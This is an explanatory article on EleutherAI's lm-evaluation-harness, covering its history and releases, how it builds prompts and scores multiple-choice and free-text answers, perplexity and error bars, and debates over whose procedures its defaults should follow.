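# EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and the benchmarking of open language models

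## What the harness is and how it became a standard tool

The Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, is a free program that runs language models on benchmarks and computes their scores. EleutherAI, a research group that formed in July 2020 to build open language models, started the program that summer and still maintains it. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly released models, used lm-eval to compute its Open LLM Leaderboard, and EleutherAI says hundreds of papers have used it. Many published scores for open models therefore depend on decisions that a fairly small group of contributors made about wording, examples and scoring. Researchers disagree about how much this has improved or distorted the measurement of language models.

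### Benchmarks, base models and few-shot prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short passage, and GSM8K consists of school-level maths problems. Researchers use the scores to compare models and to check whether a change in training helped. A benchmark is a stand-in for some broader ability that nobody can define precisely, as the harness's developers point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), their paper on what they learned from running the harness.

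Much of the harness's design comes from testing base models, which have only learned to continue text. Given a bare question, a base model may well produce a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. The tester therefore has to write a prompt that the right answer would naturally continue. Testers usually use a few-shot prompt. A 5-shot prompt contains five questions with their answers, then a sixth question with its answer left out. The five examples show the model the pattern without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 made this style of testing popular, and the harness's GitHub description is still "A framework for few-shot evaluation of language models".

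The word "harness" has two uses in this field. An evaluation harness sends benchmark questions to a model, collects the outputs and computes scores. An agent harness lets a model act over many steps, for instance by searching the web, running code or editing files, and passes the results of each action back to the model. lm-eval ("the harness" from here on) is an evaluation harness, and its typical test is one prompt and one response. Testing an agent requires both kinds of program, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, supports this.

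### Matching GPT-3

EleutherAI first set out to build a public replication of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but had not released for download. The group's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning, and EleutherAI later called the effort a "little hobby project". To know whether their models matched GPT-3, they had to run them on the tests OpenAI had used.

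Testing GPT-style models consistently was difficult. According to Biderman and colleagues, OpenAI had documented most of its test settings but had not released the code. Much of what later became normal practice was also missing from the GPT-3 paper. Many benchmarks dated from a period when researchers trained a model on a benchmark's own training questions and then had it choose from a closed list of labels. LAMBADA, ARC and HellaSwag, which appeared between 2016 and 2019, had no official code for testing a model that continues text. Anyone who wanted to run them on a GPT-style model had to choose the prompt wording, the examples and the scoring rule, and two teams working independently would rarely make the same choices.

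Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2023 that BBQ, a well-documented benchmark for social bias, took many hours of researchers' time and a string of "tricky judgment calls" before they could run it properly. A model release typically covers a wide range of benchmarks, and a small group that implements each one from scratch will get some wrong and have trouble telling which.

A shared program reduces this work. Suppose a group wants to run ten kinds of model on sixty benchmarks. If each pairing needs its own script, the group has to write 600 scripts. If all the models and benchmarks use the same interface, the group needs ten adapters and sixty task files, or 70 pieces of code, and an eleventh kind of model needs only one more adapter. In lm-eval, a "task" is a benchmark file that specifies the data source, prompt template, scoring rule and version number. A model's adapter is called its "back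 end".

The harness was also meant to make comparisons fair. *Evaluating LLMs*, EleutherAI's short statement of purpose, explains that minor implementation details often determine a model's measured performance, so results from one codebase can't be expected to carry over to another. It proposes running every model on exactly the same inputs with the same code, and calls the harness a "ground-truth location" for evaluating new models. That claim is too strong, and the developers have since retreated from it, writing in their 2024 paper that there is no correct way to evaluate a model, only a best way for a given purpose. Running the same code on every model makes scores comparable with each other but does not ensure that they are right.

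Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the GitHub repository to 28 August 2020 and the first citable version, v0.0.1, to September 2021. It lists seventeen authors for that version, starting with Leo Gao. An example command in the instructions from that period runs davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, on LAMBADA and HellaSwag through OpenAI's paid API. A user could run an open model on the same two tasks by changing the model name in the command.

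The harness's first major use was on EleutherAI's own 20-billion-parameter model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports the model's zero-shot and 5-shot results from the harness on language, mathematics and knowledge tasks, alongside those of GPT-3 and FairSeq, a family of open models from Meta. Its main finding about few-shot prompts is that five examples improved GPT-NeoX-20B far more than they improved GPT-3 and FairSeq models of similar size. This comparison depends on using the same prompts and scoring for every model. EleutherAI published the evaluation code along with the weights, so readers could repeat the runs on the open models.

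### BigScience and Hugging Face

BigScience, the international research workshop that trained the open multilingual model BLOOM, was the first large group outside EleutherAI to build on the harness. It made its own copy, a "fork", on 21 November 2021. The original harness gave each task one prompt template. According to the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *lm-evaluation-harness + promptsource*, the fork took its prompts from PromptSource, a shared library of templates, and by default ran each task with every template the library held for it. For a test of whether one sentence follows from another, one template might use the words "does this imply" and another "must be true". Users got a score for each wording and could see how much the scores varied.

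The fork covered only about twenty tasks at that point and was not compatible with the original. Its maintainers warned that task versioning did not fully work, and they asked anyone reporting results to give the exact code revision of three separate packages. Biderman and colleagues write that most of the papers from the workshop used the fork's support for multiple prompts to report a distribution of scores instead of a single figure. The last change to the fork dates from 9 May 2023. EleutherAI has since built support for PromptSource into the main program, which still runs one prompt per task by default.

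In 2023 Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models computed with lm-eval. Developers of open models now had a practical reason to learn the harness's settings, because Hugging Face would apply them regardless of what settings the developers had used in their own reports.

### The v0.4.0 rewrite and the releases since

Early tasks were Python modules, each with its own way of fetching data. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* and the older notes published with them describe the later changes. Version 0.2.0 added GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and its notes included a reminder to report task versions. Version 0.3.0 replaced the custom download scripts with Hugging Face's datasets library. In late 2023, v0.4.0 made a large change by turning each task into a short configuration file that names the dataset,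 provides a template for building the prompt from the dataset's fields, and lists the metrics. Researchers can change the prompt's wording by editing one line, and they need only share that file and the library's version number for others to repeat the experiment.

This large rewrite introduced new errors. In v0.4.0, the code that decides where a model's answer ends sometimes cut answers off too early, which v0.4.1 fixed. Version 0.4.2 corrected error bars that had been too large for groups of tasks such as MMLU. In the same release, a contributor rewrote the code that finds the final answer in a model's output for MGSM, a set of math problems in several languages, and the English score rose from 0 to 50%. Another change, to the prompts and answer-finding code for a set of hard reasoning problems, raised the score of Microsoft's Orca 2 from 0% to 42%. An error that lowers a score by three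 points is harder to spot than a zero, and because the code is shared, it affects every user until someone looks at the outputs.

Development has continued at a steady pace since then. The dates below come from the news list in EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), from EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025), from the package page of EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.11*, and from the notes to the May 2026 release by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*.

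| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Tasks for the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard; faster handling of models that run behind an API |
| September 2024 | Prototype support for questions that combine text and images |
| February 2025 | Support for SGLang, a program for running models quickly |
| March 2025 | Support for "steered" models, whose internal activations the user alters during the test |
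| July 2025 | Option to strip a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning before scoring |
| 4 August 2025 | v0.4.9.1 |
| December 2025 | New command-line program; model back ends become separate, optional installs |
| 13 February 2026 | v0.4.11 |
| 11 May 2026 | v0.4.12, with four new back ends and, among other new tasks, a benchmark for texts of more than 100,000 tokens |

Several of these entries are attempts to adapt the harness to models it wasn't designed for. Reasoning models are the clearest case. They write out long working before the answer, so a scorer that expects a short reply may extract the wrong part. Until v0.4.12, users could turn on a model's reasoning mode for multiple-choice tasks that score answer probabilities. This combination didn't work but produced no error message, and the harness now blocks it.

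LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* describes a further break planned for version 0.5, in which users pick the prompt format when starting a run by adding a suffix such as "@cloze" or "@mcqa" to a task's name. Existing task files are meant to keep working. The new way of loading tasks, which the guide lists under v0.5, already arrived with v0.4.12.

Leo Gao headed the author list in 2021, and Lintang Sutawika, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Hailey Schoelkopf head it now. Sutawika and Baber Abbasi signed EleutherAI's release notes for v0.4.8 as the harness team. Many others contribute occasionally, with affiliations that include IBM, Mistral AI, Charles University in Prague and a Korean securities firm. Twenty-six people made their first contribution in v0.4.12 alone. Review only partly keeps up with these contributions. An automated check in August 2025, recorded by Ecosyste.ms,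 found that reviewers had approved 22 of 30 changes. The package is still labelled "alpha", meaning early-stage software, nearly six years after it began.

### How widely people use it

The GitHub repository had 9,961 stars and 2,670 forks on 1 September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* showed about 12,200 stars on 16 April 2026, an increase of about 22%. Users can bookmark a repository by starring it with one click, which records interest rather than use, so these numbers show little more than that the project is well known and still gaining attention.

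EleutherAI says in the project's README, the introductory page of the repository, that hundreds of papers have used the harness and that dozens of organisations use it internally, including NVIDIA, Cohere, BigScience, BigCode, Nous Research and Mosaic ML. This is the developers' own claim, and it is old. The same sentence appears in EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a copy of the README whose latest news item is from September 2024, and BigScience's fork had been idle for more than a year by then. The README's figure of "over 60" benchmarks has not changed since that copy either, although nearly every release has added more. The real numbers of papers and tasks are probably higher, and the list of organisations is better read as a record of who has used the harness at some time.

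The projects people have built on the harness are stronger evidence, since building takes effort. Three libraries for training large models (GPT-NeoX, Megatron-DeepSpeed and mesh-transformer-jax) contain scripts that call the harness, so a team can test a model from within the software that trains it. The lmms-eval project began as a fork and extended the harness to images and other media. By early 2024 EleutherAI could cite papers that used the harness to test new model architectures, create new benchmarks and run controlled experiments on evaluation itself. The notes for v0.4.10 by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list new tasks from three teams in a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

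### Why each new user made it more useful

The harness is free and released under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and modify it with almost no conditions. This made it easier to adopt, but plenty of free research code goes unused, and three other factors mattered more.

Because the harness came with ready-made tasks, a team with a new model could run several dozen benchmarks on the first day, using prompts that at least some other people had checked. This gave benchmark makers a reason to add their work to the harness, since researchers are more likely to use a benchmark in their papers if they can run it with one command. Hanwool Albert Lee, for example, added KMMLU, a test of Korean knowledge written in Korean rather than translated from English, and is now listed as one of the harness's authors.

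Support for back ends grew the same way. The harness runs models through Hugging Face's library, through fast serving programs such as vLLM, and on software from NVIDIA, Intel and Microsoft. It can load compressed models, and it can load a model saved partway through training, so a team can track a score over a training run that lasts weeks. Once a contributor writes an adapter for a new kind of hardware, every existing task can run on it.

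The third reason is that other people could repeat the tests. A researcher who reports a score with the task name and library version gives readers nearly everything they need to repeat the test, without having to describe the prompt. Biderman and colleagues call this a *de facto* reporting standard. A team whose rivals report lm-eval scores is better off reporting them too, since a score from private code would invite suspicion that the code favored the team's own model. Each paper that followed the convention also added to the scores available for comparison in later papers.

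The same mechanism also spreads mistakes. Version 0.4.2 added GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in 2024. In May 2026, v0.4.12 removed a preprocessing step that had been deleting bracketed text, including mathematical expressions, from GPQA's answer options. According to the release notes, the harness had also been omitting the body of some questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension test. A score computed with the faulty code and published without a version number looks the same as a correct one.

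### Where the standard stops

The harness is much more of a standard for open models than it is at the frontier companies. OpenAI publishes its own evaluation code, simple-evals. Meta's researchers used their own implementations for the first Llama models and copied comparison figures from Google's PaLM report and DeepMind's Chinchilla report, because outsiders could not run either model. The harness's usual ARC prompt does not reproduce the ARC scores in the Mistral and Llama reports. Biderman and colleagues tried several formats until they found one whose results were consistent with the published scores, and they concluded that both companies had probably used it without documenting the choice.

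The harness is also limited by how much access developers give to their models. Many of its tasks need the probabilities that a model assigns to given pieces of text. The APIs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models do not give the harness these probabilities, so on these models it can run only the tasks in which the model writes out an answer. The harness could not run any tasks on PaLM, which Google never released in any form, and the only scores for that model are Google's own.

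EleutherAI's rule for choosing default prompts reflects this balance of power. If the people who train large models agree on a procedure, the harness uses it, even when the benchmark's official code differs. Biderman and colleagues give three reasons: those who train models are harder to persuade than those who only evaluate them, they often do not let outsiders test the models in the form their reports describe, and most users will follow their practice anyway.

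## How the harness turns a test question into a score

Besides the default prompt, a score depends on settings that control how the harness compares answers of different lengths and how it finds an answer in free text. The question below, written in the style of ARC's school science questions, illustrates these settings. Both the question and the probabilities given for it later are invented. The correct answer is B.

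Which part of a plant turns sunlight into sugar?

- A. roots
- B. chloroplasts
- C. the bark of the stem
- D. the tubes that carry its water

### From a dataset row to a prompt

The dataset stores the question as one row with named fields: the question text, the four options and the position of the correct option. The task file turns that row into a test. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, a page of the project's documentation, lists three key entries in the file. The entry doc_to_text is a template for the prompt, doc_to_choice gives the strings that compete as answers, and doc_to_target identifies the correct one. A minimal file for the plant question looks like this:

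```yaml
task: plant_quiz
dataset_path: my_data/plant_quiz
test_split: test
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: choices
doc_to_target: answer
```

The harness replaces the part in double braces with the row's question and turns `\n` into a line break. It counts options from zero, so the answer field for this row holds 1.

With this file, the model receives the question, followed by "Answer:" on a new line, but not the list of options. This is the cloze format, in which the harness compares the probability the model assigns to each full answer text. For the lettered format, a user adds the options to doc_to_text and changes doc_to_choice to the letters A to D. Changing only doc_to_text produces the hybrid format, where the prompt lists lettered options but the harness still compares the full answer texts. Biderman and colleagues needed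 to edit only two lines of the task files to switch ARC and MMLU between formats.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, the harness adds no few-shot examples by default. If the user asks for some, the harness picks them at random and separates them with a blank line. A task can instead fix the choice. The MMLU file that Biderman and colleagues print always takes the first few examples from a small set that the benchmark reserves for this purpose. If a dataset has no such set, the harness uses the training questions, or the validation questions if there are no training questions. If neither exists, it uses other questions from the test itself, so the model sees the answers to some test questions while answering others.

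### Three kinds of request

The harness next turns the row into requests in ordinary text and sends them to the model's back end. The back end splits that text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and Biderman and colleagues treat a model and its tokenizer as a single system under test. LM Evaluation Harness' *Custom Model* requires anyone who writes a new back end to supply three methods, one for each kind of request.

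| Request | What the harness sends | What the back end returns | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional log-likelihood | A prompt and one possible continuation | The continuation's log-probability, and whether the model would have written it by always taking the likeliest token | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rolling log-likelihood | A whole text without a prompt | The log-probability of the text | Perplexity |
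| Generation until a stop string | A prompt, stop strings and settings such as temperature | The text that the model wrote | Maths problems, models behind chat APIs |

The plant question needs four conditional requests, one per option. The harness uses the yes-or-no value in the back end's reply to score tasks with only one acceptable continuation. In LAMBADA, for example, the model has to predict the last word of a passage. The harness marks the model correct only if each token of that word was the model's most probable token at that position.

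### The log-likelihood of an answer

Given some text, a language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An answer such as "the bark of the stem" has several tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, and the harness adds logarithms instead. For a prompt x and an answer y with m tokens y₀ to yₘ₋₁:

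log P(y|x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 0 to m − 1

Log-likelihoods are negative for any probability below 1, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers. The logarithms are natural, so a log-likelihood of −6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.25%.

Biderman and colleagues describe how a back end computes this sum in a single pass through the model. The back end joins the prompt and the answer, then drops the answer's last token because the prediction for what follows it isn't used. The model outputs a prediction at every position, and the last m positions hold the predictions for the m answer tokens. The back end converts the raw outputs at those positions into log-probabilities, looks up the value for each answer token, and adds these values.

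A question with four options normally takes four passes through the model, one for each option. But the output right after the prompt includes a log-probability for every possible next token, so a pass for one option also scores any other option that is only one token long. The letters A to D are usually one token each, so a lettered question can need only one pass.

The calculation assumes that the back end can tokenize the prompt and the answer separately and join the two lists, but most tokenizers do not guarantee that this gives the same tokens as the full text. They usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so "chloroplasts" with a space in front and "chloroplasts" without one become different tokens. If a template ends with a space after "Answer:", the model receives a lone space and then a word without one, a rare combination in its training data. The sum is still the correct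 probability for that token sequence, but the odd split can lower an answer's score for reasons unrelated to the question.

The harness avoids most of this by moving the space into the answer. A comment in a copy of its code on Hugging Face gives " world", with the leading space, as the correct continuation of the context "hello". The harness adds that space itself, and LM Evaluation Harness' *Your First Task* warns authors not to put extra spaces at the ends of their templates. Extra spaces cause no obvious failure, but they slightly change the results.

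### Comparing answers of different lengths

The simplest scoring rule picks the answer with the highest log P(y|x). The harness reports the share of questions the model gets right under this rule as "acc". Each additional token adds a negative number to the total, so longer answers tend to have lower totals, and EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* notes that raw scoring is therefore biased towards short answers. Several corrections exist, all starting from the same log-likelihoods.

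Token normalization divides an answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens, which gives an average per token. OpenAI used either this or raw scoring for most tasks in its GPT-3 paper. Token normalization takes no extra compute, but it depends on the tokenizer. One model may split "chloroplasts" into two tokens and another into four, so the same answer gets a different divisor for each model.

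Byte normalization divides an answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model. The harness reports the resulting accuracy as "acc_norm", and LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists acc and acc_norm as the automatic metrics for multiple-choice tasks. Reporting whichever is higher on each benchmark makes a model look slightly better than it is.

Biderman and colleagues describe acc_norm as division by bytes, but in the code reproduced in LM Evaluation Harness' *Metrics*, acc_norm divides by the number of characters, and a separate metric, acc_bytes, divides by bytes. In plain English text, each character takes one byte, so the two metrics agree. A Korean character takes three bytes, but if all the options are in Korean, their lengths grow by about the same factor and the ranking rarely changes. The metrics are most likely to disagree when the options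 mix scripts, such as when one is a number and the rest are Korean words.

Mutual-information scoring subtracts the log-likelihood that the answer has without the question:

log P(y|x) − log P(y|null)

Here "null" is an empty string, a marker for the start of a text, or a neutral phrase such as "Answer:". The difference measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, so an answer no longer scores lower merely because it uses a rare word. The method doubles the number of log-likelihoods the harness must compute. Biderman and colleagues call it nonstandard, although OpenAI used it for certain tasks in the GPT-3 paper.

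### The plant question under each rule

Suppose that the model assigns the values below. The full-answer figures come from a cloze prompt, the letter figures from a lettered prompt.

| Answer | Length in bytes | Log-likelihood of the full answer | Log-likelihood per byte | Log-probability of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. roots | 5 | −6 | −1.20 | −2.5 |
| B. chloroplasts | 12 | −9 | −0.75 | −1.8 |
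| C. the bark of the stem | 20 | −12 | −0.60 | −2.2 |
| D. the tubes that carry its water | 30 | −15 | −0.50 | −2.4 |

Raw scoring picks A, the shortest answer, and byte normalization picks D, the longest. Counting the space in front of each answer would not change either result. Byte normalization overcorrects here because the later words of a long phrase are often easy to predict but still add to the divisor. For example, "water" is predictable after "the tubes that carry its", but it adds five bytes. Letter scoring picks B, the correct answer.

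For mutual-information scoring, suppose the four texts have log-likelihoods of −8, −15, −16 and −18 after the bare word "Answer:". Adding the question raises these by 2, 6, 4 and 3, so B again scores highest. The word "chloroplasts" is improbable in general but much less so after a question about sunlight and sugar.

With the same weights, the model gets the question wrong under both metrics that the harness reports by default for a cloze task, and right under the other two rules. Different numbers would favour a different rule, so the example isn't an argument for using letters. Experiments are needed to determine how much the choice of format changes real models' scores, and a later section discusses this.

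Each of these rules gives the model either one point or none. The harness can also compute a Brier score, which reflects how close the model came. According to LM Evaluation Harness, the code rescales the options' probabilities to sum to 1, then adds up the squared differences between these and the ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The plant question scores about 1.81 using the full-answer figures and 0.53 using the letters. Biderman and colleagues recommend such smoother measures for comparing models of different sizes, where accuracy may stay flat while the probabilities improve. However, the harness computes the Brier score from raw log-likelihoods, so the bias towards short answers remains.

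Rescaling also hides that the four letters together have a probability of only about 45% in this example. The most likely next token is "The", with a log-probability of −1.2, or about 30%, compared with 17% for "B". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe it as a general feature of multiple-choice testing that models put some of their probability on tokens outside the list of choices. Log-likelihood scoring ignores those tokens, but they matter a great deal if the model has to write its own answer.

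### Scoring free text

In generative scoring, the harness sends the prompt and collects the model's output until a stop string appears, such as a blank line. The stop string keeps base models from going on to write another question. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, while at higher temperatures the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output can change from run to run.

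At temperature zero, the model's reply to the lettered plant question begins with "The". The full reply might be "The answer is B" or "The chloroplasts do this". Both are correct, but a scorer that checks whether the first token is the right letter marks both wrong. A pattern that extracts the word after "The answer is" gets B from the first reply but doesn't match the second.

Biderman and colleagues trace this difficulty to what they call the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Multiple-choice scoring avoids the problem by restricting the possible answers. The problem returns when models answer in free text, and the harness mostly handles it with filters.

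A filter is a processing step between the model's output and the metric. LM Evaluation Harness' *Filters* lists common ones that extract text matching a pattern, convert it to lower case, strip spaces, or take the most frequent of several responses. A task chains filters so that each works on the output of the one before, and the last must leave a single response per question. The task can also run several chains over the same outputs and report a separate score for each.

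In the guide's main example, the model writes 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the harness scores them three ways: by the first solution, by the most common answer among the first eight, and by the most common answer among all 64. A model that solves a problem in only 40% of its attempts can still get it right by majority vote if its wrong answers are scattered, so it would be unfair to compare one model's 64-vote score with another's single attempt. The results table shows the name of the filter chain next to each score.

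These names can be misleading. One example in LM Evaluation Harness defines a "strict" chain, which extracts the number after "The answer is", and a "flexible" chain, which extracts nothing and only ignores capitalization. If the stored answer is 42, a model that writes "The answer is 42" passes the strict test but fails the flexible one.

After filtering, a metric compares the response with the stored answer. The usual metric is exact match, which can be set to ignore punctuation or particular symbols, so that "$1,000" and "1000" count as the same answer. The documentation is inconsistent about whether exact match is the default. The tutorial says it is, but the scoring guide tells people writing generative tasks to name a metric themselves. For harder cases, they can write a custom scorer. One example in the harness's *lm_eval.scorers* runs code the model has written, and another uses a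 second language model to grade the answer, so the score also depends on the choice of grading model.

Pattern matching favours models that happen to write in the style the task's author expected. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code or the raw outputs, readers can't separate a model's knowledge from its compliance with the format. The harness can save every output with its score, and reading twenty failures is often enough to show whether the pattern is at fault.

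The case for generative scoring is strong because people use these models to write text, but it is weaker for small base models. Such a model may assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones yet be unable to write a usable reply. Log-likelihood scoring can rank models like this when generative scoring would give nearly all of them zero.

### Removing reasoning traces

Extraction is harder with reasoning models. On the plant question, a model might write "Perhaps the answer is A, but roots take in water" in its working and give B much later, in its final line. A pattern that takes the first match would return A instead of B.

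In July 2025 EleutherAI added a setting called think_end_token. The user enters the marker that a model puts at the end of its reasoning, and the harness discards the reasoning so that the filters work only on the final answer. The setting works for models run through Hugging Face's library, vLLM or SGLang. Markers differ between models, so the user has to know the right one. Leaving the setting out may lower the score for the same model on the same task.

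Removal works only if the output contains the marker. Every generation has a maximum length, and a model that reaches it in the middle of its reasoning never produces the marker or a final answer. The score then reflects the length limit as much as the model's ability. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, a guide to a different evaluation tool, deals with this by comparing the number of responses that started reasoning with the number that finished. If the numbers match, the limit was long enough. The same check is worth making on the harness's saved outputs before concluding that a reasoning model is bad at maths.

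### Perplexity and bits per byte

Rolling log-likelihood involves no question at all. The harness gives the model a text, such as a set of encyclopedia articles, and measures how well the model predicts it. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / N)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

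Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so it is a poor basis for comparing different families of models. Suppose two models both assign a log-likelihood of −500 to a 1,000-byte text. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, which gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, which gives a perplexity of e²·⁵, or about 12.2. The second model looks much worse even though both gave the text the same probability.

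Bits per byte removes the dependence by dividing by the text's length in bytes, B, which no tokenizer can change:

bits per byte = −log P(text) / (B × ln 2)

The factor ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Both models in the example get 500 / (1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.72. This is also the average number of bits per byte that an ideal compression program using the model's predictions would need. The harness also reports word-level and byte-level perplexity, which replace N with the number of words or bytes. Bits per byte is the base-2 logarithm of byte-level perplexity, so the two always rank models the same way.

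The harness also has to split long texts, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. If the limit is 2,048, a text of 4,500 tokens is cut into three windows. The first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them. Press and colleagues, whose work Biderman and colleagues summarize, called this the "early token curse". A model with a shorter limit needs more windows, so it has to predict more of these early tokens and gets a worse score.

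Overlapping windows reduce the effect because most scored tokens then have plenty of text before them. They also take more computing time. If each window moves forward by only half its length, the model has to make about twice as many passes. The harness uses windows that don't overlap, except at the end of the text. LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class* describes how the final window, which is usually short, gets earlier text as context, and how the harness scores only the tokens it hasn't already counted.

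### From single questions to a score with an error bar

For most tasks, the harness reduces repeated attempts at a question to one value, keeping only the first attempt by default, and then averages over all questions to get the final score. A benchmark with several parts can be averaged in more than one way. MMLU's official score is the mean over all its questions. Averaging its 57 subject scores instead gives small subjects extra weight and can move the result by several points.

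Next to each score the harness prints a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary by chance. When every question counts as 1 or 0 and a share p of the n answers is correct, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, has 1,172 test questions. If a model gets 38% of them right, the standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,172), or 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 38% ± 2.8 points. Biderman and colleagues report this result for GPT-NeoX-20B in the cloze format. The harness prints the standard error of 1.4 points, and a reader who mistakes it for the 95% margin will think the score is about twice as precise as it is.

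Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. A model that solves half of them has a 95% margin of error of almost 8 points, which is larger than many of the improvements developers announce.

Some metrics have no simple formula for their standard error. BLEU, for example, scores a whole set of translations at once by counting the word sequences they share with reference translations. For these metrics the harness uses a bootstrap. It draws many new sets of results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then recomputes the metric for each set and measures the spread of the values. In a code comment reproduced in LM Evaluation Harness, the comment's author writes that the estimate is slightly biased and that they couldn't work out the right correction. The bias is negligible for large benchmarks.

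The standard error estimates only how much the score would change with a new sample of questions. It assumes that the benchmark is a random sample from a larger pool of similar questions and that the questions are independent. In reading-comprehension tests, several questions often share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

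Separate margins of error can also hide a real difference between two models, because they don't take into account that both models answered the same questions. Suppose one model scores 38% on ARC-Challenge and another 40%, so that their intervals overlap. If the second model got 40 questions right that the first missed, and missed 17 that the first got right, its lead is 2.0 points with a 95% margin of only 1.3. This calculation needs the result for each question, which is one reason Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to publish model outputs together with scores.

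The printed error doesn't include the effect of the prompt or variation between runs. Switching GPT-NeoX-20B from the cloze to the lettered format lowers its ARC-Challenge score by about 11 points, four times the 95% margin. Variation between runs hardly matters with log-likelihood scoring, since the same model gives nearly the same numbers each time, but it can matter a lot with sampled text. Biderman and colleagues reprint Lukošiūtė's analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic models on GPQA, in which ten runs per model, shown with confidence intervals, lead to very different conclusions from a single run.

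A user can account for part of this variation by setting the number of repeats and averaging the results, though computing time rises in proportion. Variation caused by changes of software is harder to account for. EleutherAI warns that vLLM sometimes produces different output from Hugging Face's library for the same model. It treats Hugging Face's version as the reference and supplies a script for comparing the two.

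## Three views of what a shared evaluation tool should do

Evaluation requires a default for each of these settings and a decision about which benchmarks are worth running. EleutherAI sets the defaults and lets users choose the benchmarks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which develops HELM, thinks evaluators should settle both in advance and publish a list of what they left out. In 2021, the year before HELM appeared, two groups of critics argued that a small set of popular benchmarks can mislead a whole field, no matter how carefully people run them.

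### EleutherAI: any test on any model

Biderman and colleagues call the harness an "orchestration" library, meant to run any benchmark on any model reliably and reproducibly. They contrast it with HELM and with OpenCompass, another evaluation library, both of which prescribe particular benchmarks. The harness is designed to be neutral about which benchmarks matter.

Neutrality makes sense if users want different things from a test. A team halfway through a training run needs a test that takes little compute and can measure progress while the model is still weak. A team building a Korean model needs Korean questions. A researcher who studies prompts may want to run a format that nobody would recommend, to see how much it lowers scores. No fixed list of tests would suit all of them. The developers also see lm-eval as infrastructure for research on evaluation itself, and that research is only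 possible if users can change any part of a test.

They are far less neutral about how to run a test. Every task comes with a default configuration that is meant to reflect good practice, so that a user who changes nothing still gets a sensible result. The difficulty is that good practice is often disputed. The developers settle disputes with a priority list:

1. If the people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, the harness uses that procedure.
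2. Otherwise it uses the benchmark's official implementation, provided this is clear and unambiguous.
3. If there isn't one, it uses whatever the people who evaluate models widely agree on.
4. If several implementations are common and none has won out, the developers pick the one they prefer, again favouring those in papers about training models.

The project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *lm-evaluation-harness* reproduces, calls these "guidelines and not rules" and allows exceptions in special circumstances.

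The people who wrote a benchmark come second because much of the official code predates prompting. In a timeline of well-known benchmarks, Biderman and colleagues found that current practice differs from the original paper for all except MMLU and MATH, a set of competition maths problems. For the older benchmarks, the harness follows the procedure in the paper that first turned the dataset into a prompted task, often the GPT-3 paper, whose results EleutherAI had set out to match.

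Biderman and colleagues give four reasons for putting model trainers at the top of the list. Three concern trainers' influence over the field. The fourth is that trainers use new models before anyone else, and so tend to find out early which ways of testing them work. The README adds that people will compare scores across papers whatever EleutherAI advises, and that matching other groups' procedures reduces the harm when they do.

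Only the argument from early access gives a reason to think the trainers' procedure is better. The other arguments show that it is likely to prevail. That is a good reason to adopt it in a tool meant mainly for comparison, but it gives little reason to trust the score as a measure of ability.

### The cost of following developers

The strongest evidence against the top rule comes from the same paper. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as "advertisements" and note that companies have to justify enormous investments, attract customers and keep up with rivals. Developers are therefore under pressure to pick tasks and prompts that make their models look good and to report a single run without its uncertainty. In the paper's words, the field has accepted that developers "grade their own homework", which makes it uncomfortable to take the default procedure from them.

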